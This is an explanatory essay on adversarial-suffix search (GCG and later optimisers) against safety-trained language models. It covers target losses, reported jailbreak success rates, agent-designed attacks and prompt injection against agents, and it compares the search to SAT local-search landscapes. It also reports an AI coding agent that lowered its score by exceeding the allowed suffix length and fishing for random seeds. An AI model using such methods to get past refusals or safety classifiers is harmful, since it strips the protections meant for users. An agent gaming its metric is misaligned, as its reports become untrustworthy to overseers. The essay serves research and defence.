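# Why discrete search over tokens finds adversarial suffixes so reliably

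## What a suffix search does and how often it succeeds

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text that, when added to the end of a request, makes a safety-trained language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The string is usually meaningless to a human reader. Researchers find these strings with a program that starts from an arbitrary suffix, changes one piece at a time, and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. Llama-2, an open model that many of these experiments attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 text units, so there are 32,000^20 possible suffixes of 20 units, a little over 10^90. The best-known search program scores about 256,000 of them in a full run, and on some models it nearly always finds a suffix that works.

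### Tokens, refusals and the target loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its vocabulary is the full set of them. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A chatbot produces its answer by picking one token based on those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and computing again. The probability of a phrase is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

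A model trained only on internet text continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers tune it further. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two usual methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it towards answers that human raters preferred. Safety training is the part of this tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. After a request that the training covers, an opening such as "I'm sorry" becomes very likely and one such as "Sure" very unlikely. But no token's probability reaches zero, and every change to the context shifts all the probabilities a little.

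The user of a chatbot controls only part of that context. The application wraps each message in special markers that show whose turn it is, and the marker that opens the model's turn comes after everything the user typed. Even a suffix at the very end of the user's message is therefore separated from the answer by tokens the user can't change. Carlini and colleagues point out that this makes the problem much harder than it was for earlier text optimisers, which could adjust the tokens right up to the output.

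To search at all, the program needs a score for each suffix. "Did the model comply?" is a poor one, because it is almost always no at the start and gives no hint of which way to go. The usual substitute is the target loss. The searcher picks a target phrase, typically an agreeable opening to the answer, and measures how unlikely the model is to begin with it. Write *s* for the suffix, *c(s)* for the full context (request, suffix and chat markers), and *y*₁, …, *y*ₕ for the tokens of the target phrase. Then

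$$L(s) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_h \mid c(s)) = -\sum_{i=1}^{h} \log p(y_i \mid c(s), y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the target is the harmless three-token phrase "purple garden gate". With the current suffix, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.001, the second (once the first is there) 0.5, and the third 0.8. The phrase therefore has a probability of 0.0004, and the loss is about 7.8. If replacing one token in the suffix raises the first probability to 0.01, the loss falls to 5.5. The model would still open with the phrase only four times in a thousand, so nobody reading its answers would notice a difference, but the search counts the lower loss as a large improvement.

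Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful output goes on producing it without further pushing, which is why an opening phrase can be enough. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behavior. It uses target phrases that restate the request, because a suffix could also make a bare "Sure" more likely by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

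Even the longer target is only a proxy for what the searcher wants, and it can fail. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a search for one suffix that would work on many requests got two Qwen2.5 models to appear to comply, but they then talked about Marvel characters and fitness tips. On average, the proxy works well. In *TROPT*, a software framework for such searches, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ranked 14 optimisers by the loss they reached and by how harmful the resulting answers were, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

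### The loop, and what the searcher can see

Nearly all these programs repeatedly propose some token replacements, score the resulting suffixes, and keep the best. They differ mainly in how they propose replacements.

Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, in July 2023, and it is still the field's reference point. With 20 suffix positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token, and computing the exact loss for each would take a separate run of the model. GCG instead computes the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough, first-order estimate of the effect of every replacement in one pass. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens at each position, draws 512 replacements at random from the shortlists, computes the exact loss for each, and adopts the best. The published runs repeat this for 500 steps. In the algorithm as published,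 the best replacement in each batch is adopted even if it is slightly worse than the current suffix, so the loss can sometimes rise from one step to the next.

GCG is a small modification of an earlier program called AutoPrompt. Both score the same number of candidate replacements per step, but AutoPrompt picks one position and tries replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues seem to have been surprised by how much this difference mattered.

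The version of the loop an attacker can run depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who hold the model's parameters and can compute gradients, attackers who can send inputs and get back probabilities, and attackers who see only text. GCG needs the parameters, so outsiders can run it only on models whose developers have released them. An attacker who gets only probabilities can still compute the target loss and run the loop, but must propose changes without gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that one such variant performed about as well as GCG with equal compute. An attacker who sees only text cannot compute the target loss. They need another score, such as a grade from a second model that reads the answers, or they must find a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the target model.

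### How expectations changed in 2023

Evidence available in June 2023 suggested that safety training had made text models hard to attack by search. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA, the two strongest kinds of text optimiser then available. ARCA changes tokens directly, while GBDA optimises a continuous blend of tokens and converts the result back to tokens. Each attack could adjust 30 tokens and aimed to produce one to three tokens of toxic output. With the adjustable tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no chat tuning. On Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

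Carlini and colleagues did not conclude that Vicuna was robust, because the same optimisers also failed most of a set of tests in which a solution was guaranteed to exist. The search was weak, so its failures left open whether the model was robust. On models that accept images, attacks through the image succeeded every time. A program can adjust pixels almost continuously, which it cannot do with text. They conjectured that a better text optimiser might make attacks through text succeed too.

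Zou and colleagues compared four optimisers, two of which, PEZ and GBDA, work through continuous values. Each optimiser had 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps, and was tested on two open chat models with seven billion parameters each ("7B"; parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network). One test required the model to output a given string exactly, and the other required it to make a reasonable attempt at a request it would normally refuse. The figures are success rates over 100 strings and 100 requests, with a separate search for each.

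| Optimiser | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 |

The models are the same in every row, so the differences in success rate come entirely from the search method. A researcher who had only PEZ would have concluded that Llama-2 was safe against this attack. On exact strings, success on Vicuna rises from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG because GCG chooses which position to change as well as which token to put there.

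Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, single strings meant to work on many requests. One suffix, found by lowering the summed loss over 25 requests, worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2. The Llama-2 figure is, oddly, higher than the 56% from searching separately for each request. Luck may have helped, since the 84% comes from one suffix and the 56% from a hundred runs, but the experiment can't confirm this. Suffixes found on open models also worked on closed models of the time. When a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

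The attack success rate, the share of requests on which the model complied, depends on how the answers are judged. Many GCG studies have counted an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrases. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared that check with having GPT-4o read and judge the answers. On the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgement. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

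### Where things stand in 2026

GCG now has more than thirty descendants, and most of their developers claim an improvement. Measured by average rank in a controlled comparison, the gains from three years of human refinement look modest. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 optimisers equal compute on four open models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. The best had an average rank of about 3, and the original GCG had about 4.5.

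Automating the refinement raised success rates further. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published optimisers with their results, plus a fixed compute budget, and let them write and test new optimisers in a loop without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The strongest published method got 47.5% of 40 held-out harmful queries past it, and the best agent-designed method got 80% past. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in outside data, and the task was to make it print one fixed word. On 50 held-out cases, the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning, and the agents' best methods succeeded every time.

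The SecAlign result is more telling because the agents had developed those methods on other, much smaller models, with random strings of tokens as targets, so they could not have exploited a quirk of the final test. They had simply become better at lowering the loss. Most of the gain came from recombining published ideas and adjusting settings. When the researchers withheld the library, the best loss that Claude Opus 4.6 reached on the random strings was 2.12 instead of 0.12. Late in one run, the agent began to lower its score by lengthening the suffix past the allowed size and searching for favourable random seeds, which did not improve results on the held-out queries. Designers of defences have started to use the same procedure on their own work. In *Heads of Security* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol ran a Claudini-style loop against a new defence against prompt injection, the planting of instructions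 in material that a model reads.

Suffix search has had much lower success rates in other recent tests. Tan and colleagues got 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. Their success rate fell as model size rose from 0.5 to 1 to 20 billion parameters, and they interpret this as a sign that larger models have more complex loss landscapes. But they didn't measure the landscapes, and the three models come from different families with different safety training. They also ran only 200 steps of 100 candidates, about a thirteenth as many candidates as Zou and colleagues tried.

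*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of size with more control by comparing models within a family. Among classifiers without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On a spam-detection task, GCG did better against one model than against another with a fiftieth as many parameters. On requests that models should refuse, the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better as their size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each example of safety training, in which case size would help only by making that training more effective.

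Success rates also depend on the setting. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests attacks on AI agents that read and act on emails and calendars. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out a specific wrong action. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. A rival method, in which a language model writes the planted text and revises it using only the agent's responses, succeeded in 45.2%. The text GCG found on open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

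Nearly every high success rate for direct search, then, comes from an open model, often a small or old one. *SALSA* (2026), a November paper on generating suffixes, still reports results on Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as its closed targets. The public evidence on leading closed systems is different. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them before and after release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found a universal way around the safeguards of every system they tested, though the expert time needed has risen for some models. The report gives no success rate for one-token-at-a-time search.

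### Three claims inside "reliably"

People who say that search finds suffixes reliably are making three claims at once: that working suffixes exist, that search can reach them, and that it can do so within a practical search budget. The evidence for each claim differs in quality.

One successful search proves that a working suffix exists for that model and that request, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, as the summer of 2023 showed. In the recent Claudini results on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the older method succeeded on 19 of 40 queries and the newer one on 32, so the older search missed a working suffix for at least 13 queries. Tan and colleagues measured a 4% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, and any number of the failures could be similar misses.

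Adversarial suffixes exist, but finding one still requires search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) included a control condition that filled the suffix with random tokens and tried it once, with no search. This did not account for the attack's success.

The main dispute is over whether search can reach a working suffix. Nasr and colleagues, two of whom helped to create GCG, called gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" in 2025 and recommended methods that work on text directly. Hofer and colleagues blame GCG's poor results against agents on unstable optimisation at reasonable compute budgets. But Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rises smoothly as the attacker uses more compute, against both ordinary models and models trained to withstand attack. If that pattern is general, a published success rate depends on how much compute the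 attacker used, and a low one may only mean that the run stopped early. Search seems to work well on small open chat models and inconsistently elsewhere, and its success seems sensitive to details of the optimiser that its designers thought were minor.

Ben-Tov and Sharif give a figure of about 3 × 10^17 floating-point operations for one original GCG run. The standard estimate used in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) leads to the same figure. It assumes that one pass of the model takes twice the number of tokens times the number of parameters, which is 1.2 × 10^12 operations for a 75-token prompt and an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 3 × 10^17 for 256,000 passes. The gradient adds little to the total. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which uses only 128 candidates per step, doubling the assumed compute for the gradient pass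 changes the total for large models by about one per cent. *One Leak Away* (2025) measured roughly ten minutes per prompt for GCG on Llama-2-7B.

Ten minutes of computing is very little by security standards, but the figure is incomplete. It covers only the final run, and the agents in Claudini needed around a hundred experiments to design the optimiser that such a run uses. In the estimate, a suffix copied from somebody else's search also takes no computing time.

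## What a search landscape is, with logic formulas as the model case

Whether a search that changes one token at a time can reach a working suffix depends on the suffixes in between. A simple program will follow a chain of small improvements if one leads most of the way, but it gets stuck if the improvements run out early, even if many working suffixes exist elsewhere. Researchers call this arrangement of suffixes a landscape, a term theoretical biologists first used to describe evolution and that is now common in physics and computer science.

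### Candidates, neighbours and scores

A landscape consists of a set of candidates, a rule that determines which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. Stadler, in *Fitness Landscapes*, warns that biologists look for high scores and physicists for low ones, which changes only the sign. Here low scores are better, as with the target loss.

In *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring*, Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026) write the three parts as a triple $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{N}, f)$. Their candidates are all strings of $n$ symbols from an alphabet of $r$ symbols, and in their simplest neighbourhood two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one position. Each string then has $n(r-1)$ neighbours. Suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 fit this description, and each has 639,980 neighbours. At most $n$ changes turn any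 string into any other, so a working suffix, if one exists, is at most 20 replacements away, but a program without guidance has 639,980 options at every step.

Stadler would reserve the term for cases where the score is a property of the candidate itself and stays at least roughly constant over time. The target loss on a fixed model meets that condition. A second model's grade of the answers meets it less well, because a chatbot that picks its tokens at random can answer the same suffix differently on two attempts and so get different grades.

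A local minimum is a candidate with no better neighbour. It may still be a poor candidate, since much better ones can lie two changes away. The global minimum is the best candidate. Steepest descent always moves to the best neighbour and stops when no neighbour is an improvement. The basin of a local minimum is the set of starting points from which steepest descent ends there. Ties can make basins ambiguous, because two equally good moves may lead to different local minima.

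A plateau is a connected set of candidates with the same score, so a search can move from any member to any other without changing the score. It is a bench if some neighbour of the set scores better. These terms come from *When Gravity Fails*, by Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz, which calls the members next to a better candidate exits. A candidate in the middle of a bench has no better neighbour and so counts as a local minimum, although a few sideways moves would lead to an improvement. On a plateau without exits, sideways moves cannot reach a better candidate, so the search has to accept a worse score first.

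### Same candidates, different landscape

Whether a candidate is a local minimum depends partly on which changes the search allows. Gasse and colleagues show this with the dominating set problem, where the task is to mark as few points of a network as possible so that every point is either marked or directly linked to a marked one. Suppose a hub is linked to five outer points, and all the outer points are marked but the hub is not. If the only allowed change is to add or remove one mark, this is a local minimum, even though marking only the hub would cover every point. Removing a mark leaves an outer point uncovered, and marking the hub raises the count to six.

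If swaps are also allowed, the search can move one mark from an outer point to the hub, which keeps the count at five, and then remove the other four marks one by one. The candidates and their scores are the same as before, but the dead end is gone. Gasse and colleagues prove that swaps remove the dead ends on every tree (a connected network without loops), so a search that accepts equal or better moves can always reach the optimum, though perhaps slowly. With single changes alone, every tree outside one special family has dead ends.

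Larger neighbourhoods take longer to examine. If a suffix search could replace two tokens at once, each suffix would gain about 195 billion neighbours. If every candidate were a neighbour of every other, there would be no dead ends, but the search would just be trying candidates blindly.

Changing the score has an equally large effect. Stadler compares two landscapes on the same set of roughly one million strings of 20 two-valued symbols, where each move changes one symbol. The first landscape takes its scores from a spin glass, a physics model in which every pair of tiny magnets has a random tendency to line up or to oppose each other. This landscape had 70 local minima. The second gives every string an independent random score, and it had 49,935.

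In *One Operator, One Landscape*, Jones argues for separating a landscape from the strategy for searching it, with each kind of move defining its own landscape. By this definition, AutoPrompt and GCG searched the same landscape when Zou and colleagues compared them, because both replace one token at a time and use the target loss. GCG's higher success rate therefore came from a better search strategy.

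### Satisfiability and its local searches

Suffix landscapes are far too large to write out, and a model with billions of parameters computes their scores. The landscape of a logic formula can be small enough to fit on a page, and computer scientists have studied local search on logic formulas since the early 1990s.

A formula has variables, each of which is true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses. A clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or", so one true part makes the whole clause true. An assignment gives every variable a value. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. Researchers translate many other problems into this form, including planning, circuit diagnosis and network colouring.

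In the search landscape of a formula with $n$ variables, the candidates are the $2^n$ possible assignments. Two assignments are neighbours if they differ in one variable. An assignment's score is the number of clauses it violates, so a solution scores zero.

Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced a local search called GSAT, which works as follows:

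1. Start from a random assignment.
2. If it violates no clause, output it and stop.
3. Otherwise, work out the score after each possible flip of one variable. Make the flip that gives the lowest score, choosing at random among ties.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of flips, then go back to step 1 with a new random assignment. After a fixed number of such tries, give up.

Step 3 always makes a flip, even if the best one leaves the score unchanged or makes it worse. GCG as published has the same feature. Selman and Kautz (1993), in *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing*, suggest about ten flips per variable before restarting. They report that the fastest systematic search methods could solve hard random formulas of up to 350 variables in about an hour, while GSAT with added random moves solved formulas of 1,500 variables in less time.

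Random moves are the main idea in WalkSAT, which goes back to *Noise Strategies for Improving Local Search* (Selman, Kautz and Cohen, 1994). That paper compared three ways of escaping local minima, and a mixture of greedy and random moves did best. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) gives the rule in its now standard form. WalkSAT picks a violated clause at random and, for each variable in it, counts the clauses that flipping the variable would break, that is, turn from true to false. If some variable would break no clause, WalkSAT flips it. Otherwise, it flips a random variable from the clause with a fixed probability, and the rest of the time it flips the one that breaks the fewest clauses. Flipping any variable in the chosen clause makes that clause true.

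In 1991, Papadimitriou analysed a version that does no counting. It picks a violated clause at random, flips a random variable in it, and repeats. *Relaxation and Metastability in the RandomWalkSAT search procedure* describes this pure random walk and its two possible outputs, "Satisfiable" and "Don't know".

### Seven clauses worked through

Take three variables and seven clauses:

$$(x \lor y \lor z),\quad x\to y,\quad x\to z,\quad y\to x,\quad y\to z,\quad z\to x,\quad z\to y.$$

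The first clause requires at least one true variable. The implication $x \to y$ means "not $x$, or $y$", so only a true $x$ with a false $y$ violates it. The six implications force all three variables to be equal, so the only solution sets them all to true.

Three digits give the values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ in order, so 100 means that only $x$ is true. Assignment 000 violates only the first clause, so it scores 1. Assignment 100 violates $x \to y$ and $x \to z$, and 110 violates $x \to z$ and $y \to z$, so each scores 2. By symmetry, every other assignment that contains both 0s and 1s also scores 2. Assignment 111 satisfies every clause and scores 0.

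All three neighbours of 000 score 2, which makes 000 a local minimum. The six mixed assignments form a ring (100, 110, 010, 011, 001, 101 and back to 100) in which each step flips one variable. The ring is a plateau, and also a bench, because each assignment on it has a better neighbour. But for 100, 010 and 001 that neighbour is the local minimum 000, and only the three assignments with two true variables are next to 111.

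Steepest descent stops at 000. From an assignment with one true variable it moves to 000, and from one with two it moves to the solution, 111. The basins of 000 and 111 therefore hold four assignments each, so a random start leads to the solution half the time. GSAT does no better within a single try. It has to flip a variable at 000, so it moves to a neighbour with score 2, where the best available flip leads back to 000. Frank and colleagues noticed that GSAT can step off a one-candidate minimum for this reason, but then return to it or to another minimum nearby. GSAT therefore relies on new random starts to solve this formula, and needs two tries on average.

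The pure random walk gets out of 000 without a restart. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of flips to reach 111 when $k$ variables are true. At 000 the only violated clause is the first one, and any flip makes one variable true. At 100 both violated clauses contain $x$ and one false variable. Flipping $x$ leads back to 000, flipping the other leads to two true variables, and the two are equally likely. At 110 the walk picks a clause containing $z$ and one true variable, and with equal chances it makes $z$ true and finishes or falls back to one true variable. Hence

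$$E_0 = 1 + E_1,\qquad E_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 E_0 + \tfrac12 E_2,\qquad E_2 = 1 + \tfrac12 E_1.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $E_1 = 3 + E_2$, and putting that into the third gives $E_2 = 5$. So $E_1 = 8$ and $E_0 = 9$.

The standard WalkSAT rule is quicker. At 110, making $z$ true breaks no clause, so WalkSAT always does it and finishes in one flip. At 000 and 100, every flip it considers breaks equally many clauses, so it chooses at random. The last equation becomes $E_2 = 1$, and the other two then give 4 and 5.

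| True variables | Assignments | Violated clauses | Expected flips, pure random walk | Expected flips, standard WalkSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine flips is a poor result for a formula with eight assignments, since trying them all would be quicker, but the comparison changes with more variables. A formula could have 20 variables, one clause requiring at least one of them to be true, and all 380 implications between pairs. An assignment with $k$ true variables then violates $k(20-k)$ implications. Every route from the all-false assignment, which scores 1, to the all-true solution passes through assignments that violate 100 clauses. Hoos and Stützle, in *Search Space Structure and SLS Performance*, call the extra score a search must accept on the way the barrier height, which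 here is 99. A search that favors low scores has almost no chance of crossing it. The pure random walk reaches the solution in 400 flips on average, although there are more than a million assignments.

It can do this because it ignores the total score and uses the violated clauses. If an implication between two variables is violated, at least one of them has the wrong value, so flipping one at random moves towards the solution at least half the time. Papadimitriou used this to prove that the walk solves any satisfiable formula with two-part clauses in a number of flips that, on average, grows at most with the square of the number of variables. *WalkSAT is linear on random 2-SAT* (2024) improves this to linear growth for random formulas of that kind. The example has one longer clause, but it is violated only when every variable is false, and then any flip moves towards the solution. From the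 all-false assignment, the walk takes exactly $n^2$ flips on average, which is 9 for three variables and 400 for 20.

A third way out of the dead end is to change the score. Selman and Kautz gave each clause a weight, the number of times it counts in the score, and raised the weight of every clause still violated at the end of a failed try. They describe this as filling in local minima while the search runs. Suppose a try on the seven clauses ends at 000. The first clause now counts twice, so 000 scores 2 like its neighbours. Together, 000 and the ring form a single bench of seven, whose exits all lead to 111. GSAT could never leave 000 before, but now it reaches the solution from there in four flips on average. On a hard colouring problem with 200 variables and 2,262 clauses, Selman and Kautz found no solution in 1,000 tries without weights, while 80 of 1,000 tries succeeded with them.

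### How far suffix search resembles SAT

Like GSAT, GCG keeps one complete candidate, changes one position at a time and takes the best change it has examined. The two search landscapes differ in ways that affect which findings about GSAT also apply to GCG.

| | SAT | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|
| Values per position | 2 | tens of thousands |
| Neighbours of a candidate | one per variable | about 640,000 for 20 tokens on Llama-2 |
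| Score | number of violated clauses | target loss, a real number |
| Score of a solution | exactly 0 | no fixed value |
| Test for a solution | evaluate every clause | a judge assesses the answer |

GSAT can examine every neighbour at each step, but GCG computes the exact loss for fewer than one in a thousand. If none of those lowers the loss, GCG may be at a local minimum or may have missed a better neighbour, and on most real runs nobody checks which.

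Ties are unavoidable in SAT. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has about $10^{30}$ assignments but at most 431 different scores, and searches on such formulas spend much of their time on plateaus. A real-valued loss hardly ever gives two neighbours exactly the same score, and Frank and colleagues thought searches with real-valued scores were unlikely to have plateaus. Such searches can still reach regions where the differences between neighbours are too small to help.

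Suffix search also has nothing like a violated clause. Papadimitriou's walk crosses the barrier because each violated clause narrows the error down to two variables. The target loss is a single number that depends on all the tokens together. A high loss doesn't mean any particular token is wrong, since a token that hurts one suffix may help another. So the proofs about random walks on formulas don't apply to suffix search, although its landscape can still be described in terms of minima, basins and benches.

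The suffix problem is easier in one respect. A SAT solver needs a score of exactly zero, and an assignment that comes close is often useless. In Selman and Kautz's example of planning problems, an assignment that violates a few clauses corresponds to a plan in which blocks suddenly jump from one place to another. The target loss never reaches zero, but once it falls below about 0.69, the model is more likely than not to begin with the target phrase. A suffix search can therefore succeed even if it ends at a local minimum well short of the best suffix.

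Checking whether a suffix works is less certain than checking a SAT solution. Anyone can check a proposed SAT solution by evaluating each clause, and everyone will get the same result. With suffixes, a low loss doesn't guarantee compliance, and two judges can disagree about whether the same answer complies. Some suffix tasks are closer to SAT, such as making a model print a given string, where the output either matches or doesn't.

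### Why a failed search proves nothing

A failed local search shows only that the candidates it tried don't work. Suppose the example had an eighth clause, requiring at least one of the three variables to be false. The new formula would have no solution, because the implications still force all the variables to be equal and now neither equal assignment is allowed. Of the eight assignments, only 111 would have a different score, 1 instead of 0. A search that hasn't yet tried 111 therefore has no information that distinguishes the two formulas.

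It is easy to try all eight assignments, but not all the assignments of 100 variables. For a formula that size, a proof that no solution exists has to cover all the assignments at once, as the argument about equal variables does. Logicians have a systematic method for this called resolution, which combines clauses into new ones until it derives a contradiction. *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution* explains that local search over assignments can't produce such proofs, and that producing them with any kind of local search was a recognised open challenge.

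Repeated failure to find a solution can still be evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable if something is known about the chance of success on satisfiable formulas. Schöning's *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart* restarts the pure random walk after three flips per variable. It shows that for any satisfiable formula with $n$ variables and three-part clauses, the expected number of tries is at most about $(4/3)^n$, or roughly 315 for 20 variables. The probability that a satisfiable formula survives ten times that many tries without a solution being found is below 1 in 20,000. *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* calls this proving unsatisfiability "in a probabilistic sense", since more tries can make the remaining doubt arbitrarily small.

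Schöning's bound holds for every formula, whatever its landscape. Nobody has a comparable bound for GCG on a language model, where the chance of success per run could be one in ten or one in a billion. After a thousand failed attacks, a developer can estimate how often that attack succeeds on that model, but can't calculate from the estimate the probability that no working suffix exists.

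## What counts as a solution, and how many there are

The number of working suffixes depends on what counts as "working". A suffix could count if it gives the target phrase a low loss, which the program can compute at every step, or only if the model complies, which requires generating a full answer and judging it. Low loss is a proxy for compliance, and the two sets of suffixes overlap only partly, unlike in SAT, where the two definitions coincide because only a solution scores zero.

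### Why a low loss can fail

In this example, the target phrase is again "purple garden gate", and the model always picks the most likely next token, which researchers call greedy decoding. With one suffix, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.99 and 0.99, each given the tokens before it. With another, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The losses are 3.9 and 5.1, so the search ranks the first suffix higher. But with that suffix the model almost certainly opens with some other word, so the high probabilities of "garden" and "gate" have no effect. With the second suffix, it opens with "purple" and then probably continues with different words. If the target were an agreeable opening, the second suffix would be more likely to work.

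In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) found that when suffixes had a low loss but failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss on the first target token was much higher than on the later ones. The model therefore opened with a refusal, and the rest of the answer tended to follow from it.

Greedy decoding must produce the target phrase if the total loss is below about 0.69. Below that loss, the whole phrase has a probability above one half, so each token does too, given the ones before it. A search can stop at a much higher total loss, which is hard to see when the loss is averaged over the target tokens. With a 20-token target, an average loss of 0.2 is a total of 4, and all of it could come from a first token with a probability below 2%.

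A model can also produce the target phrase and then fail to help, like the Qwen2.5 models that moved on to Marvel characters. Or it can comply after an opening the searcher didn't anticipate. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) therefore describe the loss in *AmpleGCG-Plus* as "neither sufficient nor necessary" for success.

### Working suffixes that GCG throws away

A GCG run normally ends with one suffix to test, the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun instead kept every candidate GCG had scored and tried them all on the model. They used 30 randomly chosen requests, 20-token suffixes and 256 candidates per step. A request counted as broken if at least one candidate made the model comply, according to both a phrase check and a trained classifier called Beaver-Cost.

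| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored per request | 256,000 | 128,000 |
| Requests broken by the lowest-loss suffix | 20% | 93% |
| Requests broken by any candidate | 77% | 100% |
| Distinct working suffixes per broken request | 12,321 | 46,205 |
| Working suffixes as a share of candidates | about 5% | about 36% |

Keeping the candidates doesn't change the path of the search, so on 17 of the 30 requests to Llama-2, GCG had already generated a working suffix and discarded it. Suffixes with a lower loss still worked more often, which fits the correlation of 0.90 that Ben-Tov and Sharif found between loss and harmfulness across optimisers. But a loss that ranks optimisers well can still be a poor way to choose one suffix out of a quarter of a million.

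These counts need some discounting. All the candidates in one step differ from the current suffix in a single token, so 12,000 working suffixes may amount to far fewer independent discoveries. Trying 256,000 suffixes also gives the judge 256,000 chances to make a mistake. Kumar and colleagues noticed that Beaver-Cost often passed answers that neither refused nor helped. In one, the model began to explain the suffix as if it were code. When they filtered the candidates for 318 requests again with a stricter classifier, successes fell from 6.64 million to 5.05 million, so about a quarter of the solution set depended on the choice of judge. Every request still had at least one working suffix, with an average of almost 16,000.

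Success also depends on the request. *SALSA* defines an indicator $\ell(f,q,s)$, which is 1 if model $f$ violates its safety policy on request $q$ with suffix $s$ and 0 otherwise, and then a violation rate over a population of requests:

$$J(s) = \Pr_{q}\,[\,\ell(f,q,s)=1\,].$$

A search for a single request needs only one indicator to be 1, while a universal suffix needs a high $J$. In practice, a search for a single request often finds a suffix that also works on some others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG on the small model Gemma2-2B to produce 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most of the suffixes worked on at least 2% of those, or about 15 requests, so the solution sets of different requests overlap.

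### Choosing the lowest loss at every step

The loss determines where the search goes at each step as well as which suffix is tested at the end. Testing more candidates afterwards can't repair a bad choice made during the search. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, studied this choice with searches for universal suffixes. The searches used 20 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the evaluation used 200. Each search ran for 500 steps, with 128 candidates per step and a two-token target.

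Xiao compared three ways of choosing among the candidates. GCG picks the candidate with the lowest loss. GJO, an earlier method, uses an objective that drops constraints the attack doesn't need. TACS adds three things to the loss: extra weight on the opening tokens, a gradient-based estimate of how much further a candidate can improve, and a penalty on candidates that rate much higher on this score than on a simpler reference score. The figures are percentage success rates on the model used for the search.

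| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (lowest loss) | 20.5 | 30.8 |
| GJO | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| TACS without the look-ahead estimate | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| TACS without the reference penalty | 89.5 | 74.5 |
| TACS | 96.0 | 77.8 |

On Llama-3, the loss under GCG and GJO kept falling until the end, but their success rates hardly rose after about step 350. Xiao calls this reward hacking, meaning that an optimiser exploits the flaws of a stand-in measure. TACS did not always have the lowest loss, but its success rate kept climbing.

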